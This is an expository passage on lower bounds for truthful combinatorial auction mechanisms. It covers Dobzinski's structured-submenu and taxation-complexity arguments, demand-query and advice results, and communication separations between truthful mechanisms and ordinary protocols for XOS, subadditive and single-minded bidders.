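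One bidder, Erin, has a menu that depends only on the other 49 valuations, so it cannot reflect which items she wants. A bundle of 20,000 items on that menu contains 400 items she wants on average, and the chance that it contains 1,000 is below 1 in 10^137. Even a menu with 10^100 such bundles would almost certainly have none with 1,000 items she wants. If every bidder had a menu like this and received 20,000 items, welfare would be at most around $50,000, which is far too little. Some bidder must therefore face a much longer menu. The full proof also covers bundles of other sizes.

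A long menu does not by itself make the choice hard. If every bundle is free, the menu has 2^m entries and the bidder simply takes all the items. Dobzinski therefore looks for a part of the menu without such shortcuts, a structured submenu:

- All its bundles have the same number of items, k.
- Their prices are at most m and differ by at most 1/m⁵.
- Any larger bundle on the menu that contains one of them costs at least 1/m³ more.

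The last property holds because the trivial values make each extra item worth at least 1/m³ to the bidder, who would never have chosen the smaller bundle if the larger one had cost less than 1/m³ more. To get the other two, Dobzinski groups the bundles by size and by price, with prices divided into steps of 1/m⁵. There are only polynomially many groups, so at least one contains exponentially many bundles.

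### Hiding the best entry

In the second step, the other bidders' valuations and the menu stay the same. The bidder's new valuation singles out one bundle S* from the submenu, using a number t larger than m × 2^m.

| Bundle | Value |
|---|---|
| Fewer than k items | t per item |
| S* | kt |
| Any other bundle in the submenu | kt − 1/m⁴ |
| A larger bundle that contains one from the submenu | kt |
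| Any other bundle of k or more items | at least t/2^m below kt |

The first k − 1 items add t each and later ones add less and less, so the valuation is submodular.

S* is the most profitable choice. With 10 items, for example, the other bundles in the submenu are worth $0.0001 less than S* and are at most $0.00001 cheaper. Larger bundles that contain a submenu bundle are worth no more than S* and cost at least $0.00099 more. All remaining bundles are worth at least $10 less than S*, and S* costs at most $10.

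The mechanism must therefore find S* with value queries and award it. A query about a bundle in the submenu reveals only whether that bundle is S*. Queries about other bundles reveal nothing, since their values don't depend on which bundle is S*. In the worst case, the mechanism has to query every bundle in the submenu but one.

An algorithm that doesn't have to be truthful could give the bidder any bundle in the submenu and lose only $0.0001 of welfare, when a single item is worth over $10,000. The difficulty comes entirely from truthfulness, which requires giving the bidder the exact best entry even when exponentially many others are almost as good.

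### Which exponent applies to randomised mechanisms

The bound also holds for universally truthful mechanisms, which are random mixtures of deterministic truthful mechanisms. If such a mixture has a good average ratio on every input, then one mechanism in it must do well on about a 5/n fraction of the random instances from the first step. The counting argument about menus fails on less than a 1/n fraction, so it holds on some of the instances where that mechanism does well, and the mechanism must therefore offer a large structured submenu. The lower bound on the average number of queries is e^(m/n²)/(10n²m⁸), which is smaller than the deterministic bound by a factor of m².

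Published descriptions of this result differ. Dobzinski's 2016 paper on breaking the logarithmic barrier gives randomised mechanisms a smaller exponent than 1/2, citing work on mechanisms that are truthful in expectation, for which the smaller exponent is correct. For universally truthful mechanisms, the bound is m^(1/2−ε), as stated in Dobzinski's 2010 paper and the later journal article by Dobzinski and Vondrák (2016), *Impossibility Results for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations*.

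### Valuations with short descriptions

A value query reveals very little about a bidder's valuation, so a lower bound on value queries might not hold for a seller who can ask other questions. If valuations have short descriptions, bidders can report them in full, and computing time is the only obstacle. Dobzinski and Vondrák (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of Truthfulness in Combinatorial Auctions*, proved that requiring truthfulness still worsens the achievable ratio in this case. They constructed a class of submodular valuations with short descriptions for which no deterministic truthful mechanism can achieve a ratio of m^(1/2−ε) in polynomial time unless NP = RP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP. Their 2016 article extends this to universally truthful mechanisms.

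The proof must describe the valuation without revealing S*, so it uses a logical formula. A random rule assigns each bundle a string of bits, one for each variable, and a bundle in the submenu earns the bonus of 1/m⁴ if its string makes the formula true. One can quickly check whether a given bundle earns the bonus. If the formula has ℓ variables and at least one solution, and the submenu has more than 2^(2ℓ) bundles, then almost certainly some bundle earns the bonus. A truthful mechanism has to award such a bundle, and that bundle's string solves the formula. A fast truthful mechanism would therefore solve satisfiability, a standard NP-hard problem.

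The valuation also depends on the submenu, which is exponentially long and differs from one mechanism to another. Dobzinski and Vondrák therefore included a copy of the mechanism in the valuation's description. To check whether a bundle is in the submenu, one runs the copy with an additive valuation that puts a high value on each item in the bundle and zero on the rest. If the bundle is on the menu at about the right price, the copy awards it and reveals its price. Further runs, each also giving one item outside the bundle a value of 1/m³, test whether larger bundles are sufficiently more expensive.

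These valuations are artificial, and the bound does not extend to every natural class. For bidders whose item values add up until they reach a cap, earlier work proved that VCG-based mechanisms, even universally truthful ones, cannot achieve an approximation ratio of m^(1/2−ε) in polynomial time unless small circuits can solve every problem in NP. But Dobzinski's 2016 mechanism achieves √(log m) for these bidders in polynomial time, so the earlier lower bound applies to VCG-based mechanisms and not to truthful mechanisms in general.

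### Menus of lotteries

A mechanism that is truthful in expectation in effect offers each bidder a menu of lotteries over bundles and must award the one with the highest average profit for that bidder. *From Convex Optimization to Randomized Mechanisms* (Dughmi, Roughgarden and Yan, 2011) achieved a ratio of e/(e − 1), about 1.58, for coverage valuations, matching the best efficient algorithms. This gave reason to hope that such mechanisms would do much better.

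Their mechanism divides each item fractionally among the bidders, and a bidder with a fraction x of an item wins it with probability 1 − e^(−x). For coverage valuations, the average welfare is a concave function of the fractions, so standard methods can find its maximum exactly, as VCG payments require.

Dughmi and Vondrák showed that this approach fails for submodular valuations in general. Suppose the items form two equal groups, and winning at least half of either group is worth the full $1 to a bidder. Winning smaller shares a and b of the two groups is worth 1 − (1 − 2a)(1 − 2b) dollars. If the fractions are 1 for every item in one group and 0 in the other, the bidder wins about 63% of the first group, which is worth $1. If all the fractions are 1/2, the bidder wins about 39% of each group, which is worth $0.955. The bidder's value is therefore lower at the even split than at either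 extreme, so it is not a concave function of the fractions.

A small change to the valuation prevents value queries from revealing which items belong to which group. A mechanism that makes few queries can then find only balanced lotteries, worth at most $0.955, although its range contains a better lottery.

Dughmi and Vondrák turn this 4.5% gap into a power of m using a chain of sets, each a hidden half of the next. A mechanism with a good ratio must offer a valuable lottery for the smallest set. At the next level it cannot find the hidden half, so it must compensate with a lottery that includes more items. The required size grows by a constant factor at each level, beyond what the ratio alone would require. In the public projects problem, the lottery would eventually have to include more projects than the rules allow. For auctions, the proof uses Dobzinski's method to find one bidder to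 whom the argument applies, and then deals with the prices.

As a result, for some constant γ > 0, no mechanism that is truthful in expectation and makes polynomially many value queries has an approximation ratio better than m^γ. The bound also holds for mechanisms that are only approximately truthful in expectation. The table lists the bounds for submodular bidders.

| Truthfulness | How the mechanism learns valuations | Ratio it cannot achieve | Assumption |
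|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic or universal | Value queries | m^(1/2−ε) | None |
| Deterministic or universal | Short descriptions | m^(1/2−ε) | NP ≠ RP |
| In expectation | Value queries | Better than m^γ | None |
| In expectation | Short descriptions | n^γ, for any fixed n | NP ⊄ P/poly |

Dobzinski and Vondrák also studied the public projects problem with coverage valuations. They proved that, unless NP ⊆ P/poly, no efficient mechanism that is truthful in expectation has a constant approximation ratio if it must choose exactly k projects. The earlier mechanism with a ratio of 1.58 is allowed to choose fewer, so this freedom makes a large difference to truthful mechanisms.

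### One demand query is enough

The seller can find the hidden bundle S* with one demand query, by asking the bidder which bundle they would buy at one cent per item. For each missing item, a bundle with fewer than k items saves a cent but loses t in value. A larger bundle costs more and is never worth more than kt. Every other bundle of k items is worth less than S*. The bidder therefore answers S*, which would take exponentially many value queries to find.

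In his work on taxation, Dobzinski proved that, apart from complications with ties, a mechanism that is truthful for general valuations needs at least as many value queries as there are bundles on its longest menu. A fixed-price auction lets the first bidder buy any of 2^m bundles, so it cannot run efficiently with value queries. With demand queries, it needs only one query per bidder, and Assadi and colleagues achieve a ratio of (log log m)³ for subadditive bidders, which is far below m^(1/2−ε) for large m. The lower bounds for value queries therefore do not apply to any of the mechanisms with better than logarithmic ratios.

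The computational bounds remain valid, but they concern who does the computation. Answering a demand query is NP-hard for the class of valuations that Dobzinski and Vondrák constructed, so a fixed-price auction is truthful only if the bidders solve hard problems. Dobzinski and Vondrák left open whether a similar bound holds when demand queries are easy to answer. For universally truthful mechanisms, such a bound would have to be much smaller, because mechanisms that use demand queries already achieve much better ratios.

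Less is known about deterministic mechanisms. Dobzinski asked in 2010 whether they could achieve an m^(1/2−ε) approximation with polynomially many demand queries. In 2024, Ron and colleagues still listed the same question for unrestricted communication as a major open problem.

### Advice for bidders who cannot find their best bundle

The hard instances penalise a mechanism even when it gives a bidder a bundle only slightly worse than their best one. Cai, Thomas and Weinberg (2019), in *Implementation in Advised Strategies*, asked what happens if bidders can choose imperfectly but avoid choices they could easily improve.

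The first example is the public projects problem with a single submodular buyer, who may take any k of m items for free. Finding the best set is NP-hard, and the m^(1/2−ε) bound for efficient truthful mechanisms still holds unless P = NP. Yet the greedy algorithm quickly finds a set worth at least 63% as much as the best one. The buyer may know of a better set, but has no reason to take one worse than the greedy set.

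The seller therefore supplies advice, a fast program that takes the buyer's valuation and intended choice and returns either the same choice or a better one. In a general mechanism, the advice may replace a bidder's strategy only with one that is never worse, whatever the others do, and is sometimes better. A bidder follows the advice by using a strategy that the program would leave unchanged. The mechanism must achieve its ratio whenever every bidder follows the advice. This requires less of bidders than truthfulness does, because they need not find their best strategy. In the example, the ratio is 1.58.

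In a fixed-price auction, bidders need advice about which bundle to buy. Finding a bundle that gives a constant fraction of the best possible profit, or even a 1/m^(1−ε) fraction, is NP-hard. The difficulty arises when prices are close to values. A bundle worth $100 that costs $99 gives a profit of $1, and such bundles can be very hard to find.

Cai and colleagues instead compare the advised bundle with the bidder's best possible profit if all prices were doubled. At those prices, the $100 bundle would lose $98, so the advice does not have to find it. Following the advice, the bidder goes through the items in any order and buys each one that adds at least twice its price in value. Suppose an item adds $10 and costs $4. Buying it gains $6, which is at least half of the added value, and lowers the best profit available from the other items at doubled prices by at most $10. An item that adds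 less than twice its price is not worth buying at doubled prices either. Summed over all the items, the profit from the advised bundle is at least half of the best profit at doubled prices.

This is enough for good welfare. Suppose an item has a supporting price of $10, and the seller charges a quarter of that, $2.50. If someone buys the item, the seller receives $2.50. If nobody does, its owner could have bought it, and would have gained $5 even at the doubled price of $5. A bidder who follows the advice gains at least half of that, $2.50, on whatever they buy instead. So each item adds at least a quarter of its supporting price to the welfare, and the ratio is 4, compared with 2 for bidders who choose perfectly.

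The same reasoning works for the 2019 mechanism of Assadi and Singla, with slightly lower prices. Cai and colleagues obtained a ratio of (log log m)³ for submodular bidders in polynomial time, which matches the ratio with perfect demand queries up to a constant factor. Their theorem predates the mechanisms with ratios of (log log m)² and log log m and does not cover them.

The method does not carry over to XOS bidders. Advice of similar quality would turn the mechanism into an algorithm that achieves a ratio well below √m with polynomially many value queries, which is impossible for these bidders even if they are honest. Cai and colleagues did find weaker advice for all subadditive bidders. The advice is either the most profitable single item or the set of all items worth more than 1 + √m times their price, whichever brings the larger profit. It loses a factor of about √m, and no advice based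 on polynomially many value queries can do much better.

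## Impossibility proofs based on communication between bidders

Dobzinski's direct method relies on a seller who can ask only value queries, or on bidders and sellers with limited computing power. Without these limits, choosing from the menu is no longer hard, because a bidder who knows the menu can find the best entry alone and announce it in m bits, one for each item. A lower bound that covers fixed-price auctions must therefore be on communication, and its proof must rely on some difficulty other than choosing from the menu.

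*On Simultaneous Two-player Combinatorial Auctions* (2017) argues that communication is the right measure for lower bounds meant to hold against all natural mechanisms. A demand query takes little communication, since the seller sends m prices and the bidder replies with a bundle, so these bounds also apply to mechanisms that use demand queries. In 2016, Dobzinski knew of no impossibility result for truthful mechanisms in general that allowed unrestricted communication, or even just demand queries. He proposed proving one by counting the menus a mechanism may offer.

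### Counting menus

A bidder's menu depends only on the other bidders' valuations. Taxation complexity is the base-2 logarithm of the largest number of different menus that a mechanism may present to any one bidder. It equals the number of bits needed to specify one of those menus. For example, in a fixed-price auction with two bidders and m items, the second bidder's menu depends only on which items the first has bought. There are at most 2^m such menus, so the taxation complexity is at most m. The measure ignores how long a menu is and how hard it is to choose from it.

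Dobzinski proved that if a mechanism is truthful for general or for subadditive valuations, its taxation complexity is at most c, the number of bits it communicates. For XOS valuations the bound is m(c + 1). For submodular valuations the bound also grows with the number of different prices on the menus, and he left open whether this dependence is necessary.

The proof for general valuations is short if every bundle has a finite price. We can assume that menu prices never fall as items are added, so a menu has the same form as a valuation. For each possible menu, choose a valuation for Bob that presents that menu to Alice, and let Alice value every bundle at exactly its price on the menu. Alice then makes no profit whatever she buys. Add one bit to the end of the mechanism, in which Alice reports whether she made a profit. The bit is 0 for all these pairs of valuations.

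Now suppose that a bundle costs $7 on one menu and $5 on another, and that the two menus' matched pairs have exactly the same conversation. If we pair the $7 menu's Alice with the $5 menu's Bob, the conversation stays the same and still ends in 0, because each message depends only on the sender's valuation and the conversation so far. But this Alice values the bundle at $7 and can now buy it for $5. A truthful mechanism must give her a profit of at least $2, so the last bit should be 1.

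This contradiction means that no two menus share a conversation. With c bits plus the extra one, there are at most 2^(c+1) conversations, and so at most that many menus. Dobzinski's full proof does not need the extra bit and allows infinite prices.

A similar copy of the menu works for subadditive bidders, with one large constant added to the value of every non-empty bundle. Alice reports at the end whether her profit exceeds the constant. If the constant is at least the highest price on any menu, two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values, so the copy is subadditive.

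The theorem also applies to universally truthful mechanisms, because each deterministic mechanism in the mixture satisfies it. It fails for mechanisms that are truthful only in expectation. Dobzinski points to an existing mechanism of that kind for general valuations, which achieves a ratio of about √m with polynomial communication but has exponential taxation complexity.

### Why gross substitutes escape the bound

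VCG shows that the theorem needs a rich enough class of valuations. For two gross substitutes bidders whose values are whole numbers from 1 to m, VCG needs only polynomial communication. Bob's valuation v sets Alice's price for a bundle S at v(all items) − v(all items except S). The full menu determines v, because the price of the full set is v(all items), and subtracting the price of S from it gives the value of the remaining items. Different valuations therefore give different menus. The number of gross substitutes valuations is doubly exponential in m, so the taxation complexity is exponential, far above the communication.

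The proof fails for gross substitutes valuations because Alice's valuation cannot always copy her menu. Suppose there are three items and Bob values any one or more of them at $4. Under VCG, Alice gets one or two items for free and pays $4 for all three. If her value for each bundle is its price plus $10, she values one or two items at $10 and all three at $14. This valuation is subadditive, but it is not gross substitutes because it does not have diminishing returns, since the second item adds nothing and the third adds $4.

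Efficient procedures for VCG with gross substitutes bidders find Alice's best bundle without learning her full menu. Dobzinski notes that they would stop being truthful if bidders could have richer valuations, since each bidder would then have more ways to lie. He also suggests, calling it a wild speculation, that requiring truthfulness may be a minor restriction in settings where taxation complexity can far exceed communication, and a major one where the two must stay close.

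### Two bidders need only one round

In a simultaneous protocol, each bidder sends a single message without seeing the other's, and a referee allocates the items. Dobzinski proved that any truthful mechanism for two bidders, however many rounds it uses, can be converted into a simultaneous protocol with essentially the same approximation ratio and only polynomially more communication. For many other problems, by contrast, a second round reduces communication exponentially.

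In the protocol, Alice tells the referee which menu her valuation presents to Bob, and Bob tells the referee which menu his valuation presents to Alice. The referee doesn't know Alice's valuation but can list every valuation that would present the same menu to Bob, and can find the bundle that Alice would buy under each one from the menu Bob presents to her. The referee gives Alice every item that appears in any of these bundles and gives Bob the rest.

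Alice and Bob each receive at least what the mechanism would have given them, so the approximation ratio cannot be worse. This is clear for Alice. For Bob, suppose some item in the bundle he would have bought also appears in the bundle of a possible Alice. That Alice presents the same menu as the real one, so Bob would buy the same bundle if he faced her, and the mechanism would have to sell the item twice, which is impossible.

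A fixed-price auction in which Alice goes first is the simplest example of this. Alice's message specifies the bundle she buys, Bob's message is empty because his valuation doesn't affect her menu, and the referee gives Bob the remaining items.

The argument assumes that no bidder has two equally profitable bundles. Adding tiny random amounts to the values makes ties almost impossible, with a negligible loss of welfare. The two messages together contain twice as many bits as the taxation complexity.

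To prove a lower bound for truthful mechanisms with two bidders, it is therefore enough to prove one for simultaneous protocols, where incentives play no role. Dobzinski also suggested a more direct route, which is to show that any mechanism with a good ratio needs exponentially many bits to specify a menu. In 2016 he asked whether this holds for universally truthful mechanisms with XOS bidders and a ratio better than √(log m). If it did, his own mechanism's ratio would be essentially optimal. It does not, because the 2019 mechanism of Assadi and Singla achieves a ratio of (log log m)³ with polynomial communication. The question is still open for deterministic mechanisms with subadditive bidders and a ratio of m^(1/2−ε).

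### The first separation

Selling everything as a single lot needs only one message from each bidder, so simultaneous protocols for two bidders can always reach a ratio of 2. Ordinary protocols reach 4/3 for two XOS bidders. For two subadditive bidders, *Complement-Free Couples Must Communicate* (2018) proves that no protocol with less than exponential communication beats 2, whether or not it is truthful. The single-lot auction achieves 2 truthfully, so there is no gap between truthful and non-truthful protocols in this case.

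In *Separating the Communication Complexity of Truthful and Non-Truthful Combinatorial Auctions*, Assadi, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2020) proved the first gap between the approximations that truthful mechanisms and ordinary protocols can guarantee with polynomial communication. With two XOS bidders, no such deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee more than 3/4 − 1/240 of the optimum. Its approximation ratio is therefore at least 240/179, or about 1.341, while ordinary protocols achieve 1.333.

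The construction starts from one in the 2017 paper on simultaneous auctions. There are 5,400 items, and each clause assigns $1 to each of 2,700 items and nothing to the rest. If Alice receives the items covered by one of her clauses and Bob receives the remaining items covered by one of his, the welfare in dollars is the number of items that the two clauses cover together.

Alice knows a set S of 2,700 items and Bob knows a set T of the same size, and S and T share 1,800 items. Alice has exponentially many random clauses, each with 1,800 items from S and 900 from outside it. Bob's clauses relate to T in the same way. Two random sets of this size would share about 1,350 items. S and T overlap more than that, so the clauses do too. One of Alice's clauses and one of Bob's share about 1,400 items and together cover about 4,000.

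Alice and Bob may also have one special clause each. The two special clauses have no item in common, so together they cover all 5,400 items. Like her regular clauses, Alice's special clause has 1,800 items from S, and she cannot tell it apart from them. If she learned T, she could find it, because it contains only 900 items of T, while her regular clauses contain about 1,500. Two rounds are therefore enough to reveal whether the special clauses exist. In a single round, the bidders would have to describe exponentially many clauses to do so.

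This does not yet make it hard to find a good allocation, because the seller can give Alice the items of a random clause without knowing whether the bidders have special clauses. If they do, about 1,500 of Bob's items are still available, and the welfare is 4,200 out of 5,400, a ratio of 1.29. If they don't, the welfare is about 4,000, which is nearly the best possible. The 2017 paper also gives a randomised simultaneous protocol with an average ratio of 4/3 for every pair of valuations with clauses of this kind.

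Assadi and colleagues overcame this by using two pairs of sets, S₁ with T₁ and S₂ with T₂, over the same items. Alice and Bob have regular clauses from both pairs but special clauses from only one, chosen by a coin flip. The aim is for any good allocation to reveal which pair has the special clauses, which a simultaneous protocol with short messages cannot determine.

This would fail if the two pairs were unrelated. One of Alice's clauses from the first pair and one of Bob's from the second would overlap like random sets and cover 4,050 items, exactly three quarters of 5,400, so the seller would reach 4/3 without learning anything about the special clauses. Assadi and colleagues therefore chose the pairs so that S₁ also overlaps heavily with T₂, and S₂ with T₁. Adjusting the sizes of the overlaps gave the limit of 3/4 − 1/240.

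The gap is tiny. If the best allocation is worth $240 million, ordinary protocols guarantee $180 million, and no efficient deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee more than about $179 million. The proof also works only for enormous auctions. Ruling out a share of 3/4 − 1/240 + ε takes more than 10^10/ε² items, and there is a gap only if ε is below 1/240, so the auction must have more than 576 trillion items. Still, Dobzinski's reduction had produced a lower bound that holds for truthful mechanisms but not for ordinary protocols.

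### Randomised mechanisms and more XOS bidders

The theorem also rules out randomised, universally truthful mechanisms that, on every input, beat a ratio of 1.341 with probability noticeably above 1/2. This threshold is natural because a protocol that guesses which pair has the special clauses is right half the time. The theorem does not exclude a universally truthful mechanism with an average ratio of 4/3. For clauses that value each item at either $0 or $1, no argument through simultaneous protocols could exclude one, since the 2017 protocol achieves that average.

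Nor can the method separate truthful mechanisms from ordinary protocols for three or more XOS bidders. With n XOS bidders, the best ratio for ordinary protocols is

1 / (1 − (1 − 1/n)^n)

Ordinary protocols must lose a factor of 1.33 with two bidders and 1.42 with three, and the factor approaches 1.58 as the number of bidders grows. The lower bound of 1.341 for truthful mechanisms still holds with more than two bidders, because the extra ones may value nothing, but it is then weaker than the bound for ordinary protocols. A better two-bidder construction would not help, because Ron and colleagues point out that a simultaneous protocol from the 2017 paper achieves 32/23, about 1.39, for any two XOS bidders. No lower bound for simultaneous protocols with two bidders can therefore reach 1.42.

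The reduction also works only for two bidders. With three, Alice's menu depends on both Bob's and Charlie's valuations, so neither Bob nor Charlie knows enough to specify it in a single message.

### The price for a single-minded bidder

Ron and colleagues argued directly about menus instead of using simultaneous protocols. They allowed each bidder to be either single-minded or a member of one of the usual classes, because the effect of a price on a single-minded bidder is easy to follow. Such a bidder buys the one bundle it wants if that bundle is worth its price, and otherwise buys nothing.

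The argument starts with two bidders, Alice and Bob, who may be XOS or single-minded. There are a billion items and a list of possible clauses for Bob, each of which values a million items at $1 each. Any two clauses share at most 2,000 items, and the list can have more than 10^72 clauses. Bob's valuation is the maximum over some selection of these clauses, so the full set of items is worth $1 million to him. Alice wants all the items outside one particular clause H, and p is the price of that bundle on her menu.

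Now suppose that two possible Bobs, one with H in his selection and one without, present Alice with the same menu. Two cases are bad for the seller:

- Alice values her bundle at just over p and buys it, and Bob doesn't have H. The items left over are worth almost nothing to him, so the welfare is about p. Giving him everything would have achieved $1 million.
- Alice values her bundle at just under p and buys nothing, and Bob has H. The welfare is at most $1 million, but giving H to Bob and the rest to Alice would have achieved $1 million + p.

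A low price makes the first case worse, and a high price makes the second worse. The best compromise is $618,000, which gives a ratio of 1.618 in both cases. A mechanism with a better ratio must therefore present a different menu for every selection Bob might have. Identifying one of these menus takes more than 10^72 bits, so by the taxation bound for XOS valuations the mechanism must communicate more than 10^63 bits. Ordinary protocols achieve a ratio of 4/3 here too, so allowing single-minded bidders widens the gap from less than 0.01 to almost 0.3.

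The result requires that either bidder could be of either type. If the seller knew that Alice was single-minded, Alice could send her bundle and its value, and Bob could reply with the better of the two possible allocations. This protocol would implement VCG exactly using very few bits. The taxation bound doesn't apply to that auction, because a single-minded Alice cannot have a valuation that copies her menu.

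### Three bidders

The main theorem of Ron and colleagues is that, with three bidders who may each be subadditive or single-minded, no deterministic truthful mechanism with polynomial communication can achieve a ratio better than 1 + √3, about 2.73. Ordinary protocols achieve 2.

Alice is again single-minded and wants a bundle S. Bob and Charlie are subadditive, and the best allocation between them is worth $100. Efficient protocols can guarantee only $50 of this, because they cannot beat an approximation factor of 2 for two subadditive bidders. Let p be the price of S on Alice's menu.

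If Alice's value is just above p, she buys S. The remaining items may be worth almost nothing to Bob and Charlie, so the welfare is about p while the optimum is $100. If her value is just below p, she buys nothing. The items outside S may then be worth $100 to Bob and Charlie, so the optimum is $100 + p. The mechanism can still give Bob and Charlie all the items, but it finds an allocation worth only $50.

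| Price of S | Ratio if Alice buys | Ratio if Alice does not buy |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | 4 | 2.5 |
| $36.60 | 2.73 | 2.73 |
| $50 | 2 | 3 |
| $100 | 1 | 4 |

The best price makes the two ratios equal:

100/p = (100 + p)/50

This gives p² + 100p = 5,000, so p is 50(√3 − 1), or $36.60, and the ratio is 1 + √3.

The seller could avoid this dilemma by asking Bob and Charlie whether they value the items outside S, which is easy once everyone knows S. But Alice's menu cannot depend on which bundle she wants, so it must include a suitable price for every bundle she might want. The hard auctions have exponentially many candidates for S. For each candidate, Bob and Charlie value either S or the remaining items, and the prices on a good menu must reflect which of the two they value, for nearly all candidates at once.

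Here the proof needs a stronger fact about menus than how many there are. In an auction with more than two bidders, no bidder alone knows another bidder's menu. Dobzinski's menu reconstruction theorem implies that, for classes that include all subadditive valuations, the other bidders can together compute the whole menu with communication at most polynomial in the mechanism's own. So if Bob and Charlie need exponential communication to compute Alice's menu, the mechanism must use exponential communication too.

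Ron and colleagues also explain why their first attempt at a proof failed. It used subadditive valuations that hide a good division of the items among exponentially many candidates. But a mechanism can learn S from Alice, and with those valuations Bob and Charlie can use S to work out where to look. They might then find the $100 allocation, in which case the second column of ratios would no longer hold.

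The corrected proof uses valuations with two layers. The outer layer determines, for each candidate S, whether S or the rest is valuable. The inner layer hides the good division of the valuable part among exponentially many others, so Bob and Charlie cannot find it even when everyone knows S. The theorem then shows that guaranteeing more than 0.366 + 12/log m of the optimum requires a number of bits exponential in √m/log m. Because of the 12/log m term, the proof shows a gap only for auctions with about 10^27 items or more.

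Ordinary protocols achieve a ratio of 2 by trying every group of single-minded bidders to satisfy and, for each group, dividing the remaining items among the subadditive bidders with a known protocol of ratio 2. With n bidders there are at most 2^n groups, which is polynomial in m if n is at most proportional to log m. The separation therefore holds from three bidders up to a number proportional to log m. For three bidders, the best truthful ratio is between 2.73 and 3, and the single-lot auction achieves 3.

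### Many single-minded bidders

With more bidders, trying every group takes too long. *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* shows that adding succinct bidders makes ordinary protocols do worse, even though these bidders can describe their whole valuation in a short message, as a single-minded bidder can. The best ratio for ordinary protocols rises from 2 to 3 when many succinct bidders join many subadditive bidders, and from 1.58 to 2 when they join XOS bidders.

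In the XOS case, the items form a grid with one row for each XOS bidder and one column for each of 100 single-minded bidders. Each single-minded bidder wants their whole column and values it at $1. Each XOS bidder wants only items from their own row, and an exponentially long list gives the small sets of columns, say five each, that would satisfy them. Together the XOS bidders can obtain at most $100.

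If one set of five columns is on every XOS bidder's list, the seller can give those columns to the XOS bidders and the other 95 to the single-minded ones, for a total of $195. Finding the common set takes exponential communication. Without it, satisfying the XOS bidders means breaking up most of the columns, so the seller can get about $100 from either group but not from both.

For subadditive bidders, each column also contains a hard division problem. If the subadditive bidders can obtain $200 in the best allocation, the optimum is about $295. An efficient protocol can neither find the right columns nor get more than half of the $200, so it gets about $100. No efficient protocol can do much better than a ratio of 3, and a simple protocol achieves that ratio. The simple protocol finds the best allocation for the succinct bidders alone and an allocation within a factor of 2 of the best for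 the subadditive bidders alone, then picks whichever is worth more. If the two are worth A and B, the optimum is at most A + 2B, which is at most three times the larger.

The proven lower bound for ordinary protocols with a subadditive bidders is 3(1 − 4/a^(1/3)), which passes 2.73 at about 90,000 bidders. Beyond that point, the lower bound of 2.73 for truthful mechanisms no longer gives the separation of Ron and colleagues. A separation for many bidders of these types would need a lower bound above 3 for truthful mechanisms. Such a bound is still possible, because the best known deterministic mechanisms are worse than ordinary protocols by nearly a factor of √m. The 2025 paper calls the three-bidder proof the most promising starting point, since it is the first to use the full strength of Dobzinski's theory.

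### Items that only two bidders can use

Christodoulou and colleagues describe the results for two and three bidders as the only lower bounds for truthful mechanisms with polynomial communication that exceed those for ordinary protocols. In October 2026 Qiu named no others, apart from the stronger bounds for mechanisms that must be dominant-strategy truthful. Christodoulou and colleagues looked instead for auctions in which truthful mechanisms can do as well as ordinary protocols, and found some among those where each item is useful to only two bidders.

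Such an auction can be drawn as a graph in which bidders are points and each item is a line joining the two bidders who can use it. Two bidders may share many items, and each bidder may share items with many others. For subadditive bidders, Christodoulou and colleagues give a deterministic truthful mechanism with a ratio of 2 that uses only value queries. They also prove that no efficient protocol, truthful or not, can do better, so requiring truthfulness does not worsen the best achievable ratio. If k bidders can use each item instead of two, the mechanism's ratio is k.

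With general valuations, the graph structure helps only if it is simple. On an arbitrary graph with n bidders and enough items, no efficient protocol beats a ratio of n, even when no two bidders have more than one item in common. On trees, VCG can run exactly. Treewidth measures how close a graph is to a tree, which has treewidth 1, and graphs of low treewidth lie in between. In a graph of treewidth 2, the bidders can be given three colours so that the bidders of any two colours, with the items between them, form one or more separate trees.

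The mechanism for treewidth 2 finds the exact optimum for the bidders in each of the three pairs of colours, ignoring the other bidders, and chooses the best of the three allocations. Each bidder belongs to two of the pairs, so the three optima add up to at least twice the overall optimum, and the best is worth at least two thirds of it. This gives a ratio of 1.5, and no efficient protocol can achieve a ratio below 1.25. For treewidth k, the mechanism's ratio is (k + 1)/2. The mechanism is maximal-in-range, so VCG payments make it truthful.

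The best ratio for XOS bidders is still unknown. When each item is useful to two bidders, an ordinary protocol achieves 4/3, the same as for two bidders alone, but it is not truthful. The truthful mechanism for subadditive bidders also works here and has a ratio of 2. Two-bidder auctions are a special case of this setting, so the lower bound of 1.341 for deterministic truthful mechanisms applies here too. Even with only two XOS bidders, the best ratio for an efficient deterministic truthful mechanism could lie anywhere from 1.341 to 2.

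## Impossibility proofs for mechanisms that must withstand any behaviour by rivals

When the only limit on bidders' messages is that they total polynomially many bits, every proven gap between the approximation ratios of truthful mechanisms and ordinary protocols is a small constant factor. Proofs that rely on threats give much larger lower bounds for deterministic mechanisms that are dominant-strategy truthful, meaning that honesty must be best even against rivals whose behaviour is inconsistent with every valuation.

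### A threat in two messages

Suppose a seller has two paintings. Alice values one at $4 and the other at $1. Bob values one at $5 and the other at nothing. Alice names her favourite, Bob then names the painting he wants and gets it, and Alice gets the other. Nobody pays anything. The allocation always maximises welfare. The mechanism is also truthful, because an honest Bob names the painting he values whatever Alice says, so she cannot gain by lying.

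Now suppose Bob takes whichever painting Alice names. If she prefers the harbour, naming it leaves her with the garden, worth $1 to her, while naming the garden gets her the harbour, worth $4. Alice does better by lying when Bob behaves this way, so the mechanism is not dominant-strategy truthful. It is still truthful in the ordinary sense, because an honest Bob's choice never depends on Alice's message.

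Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues (2020), in *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness*, name two conditions that make such a threat possible. Bob must learn something about Alice's valuation and then have one reply that is good for her and another that is bad. The seller of the paintings can avoid the threat by not asking Alice anything.

Dobzinski's 2016 mechanism needs careful implementation for the same reason, since the same bidders compete in several trial auctions. The remedies, such as hiding the bidders' answers from each other, add little overhead.

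### When threats are expensive to prevent

Rubinstein and colleagues constructed the first auction that cannot be made to withstand any behaviour by rivals without much more communication. They start with an auction of 100 items in which each bidder must get 50. Alice values one half at $4, the opposite half at $1 and every other bundle at nothing. For every way of splitting the items into halves, Bob values one half at $5 and the other at nothing. There are about 5 × 10^28 splits, so Bob cannot describe his whole valuation. Alice can name her split in 96 bits, and Bob can then reply with a single bit. If she names the split without saying which half she prefers, Bob cannot punish her for honesty, because she values the halves of any other split at nothing.

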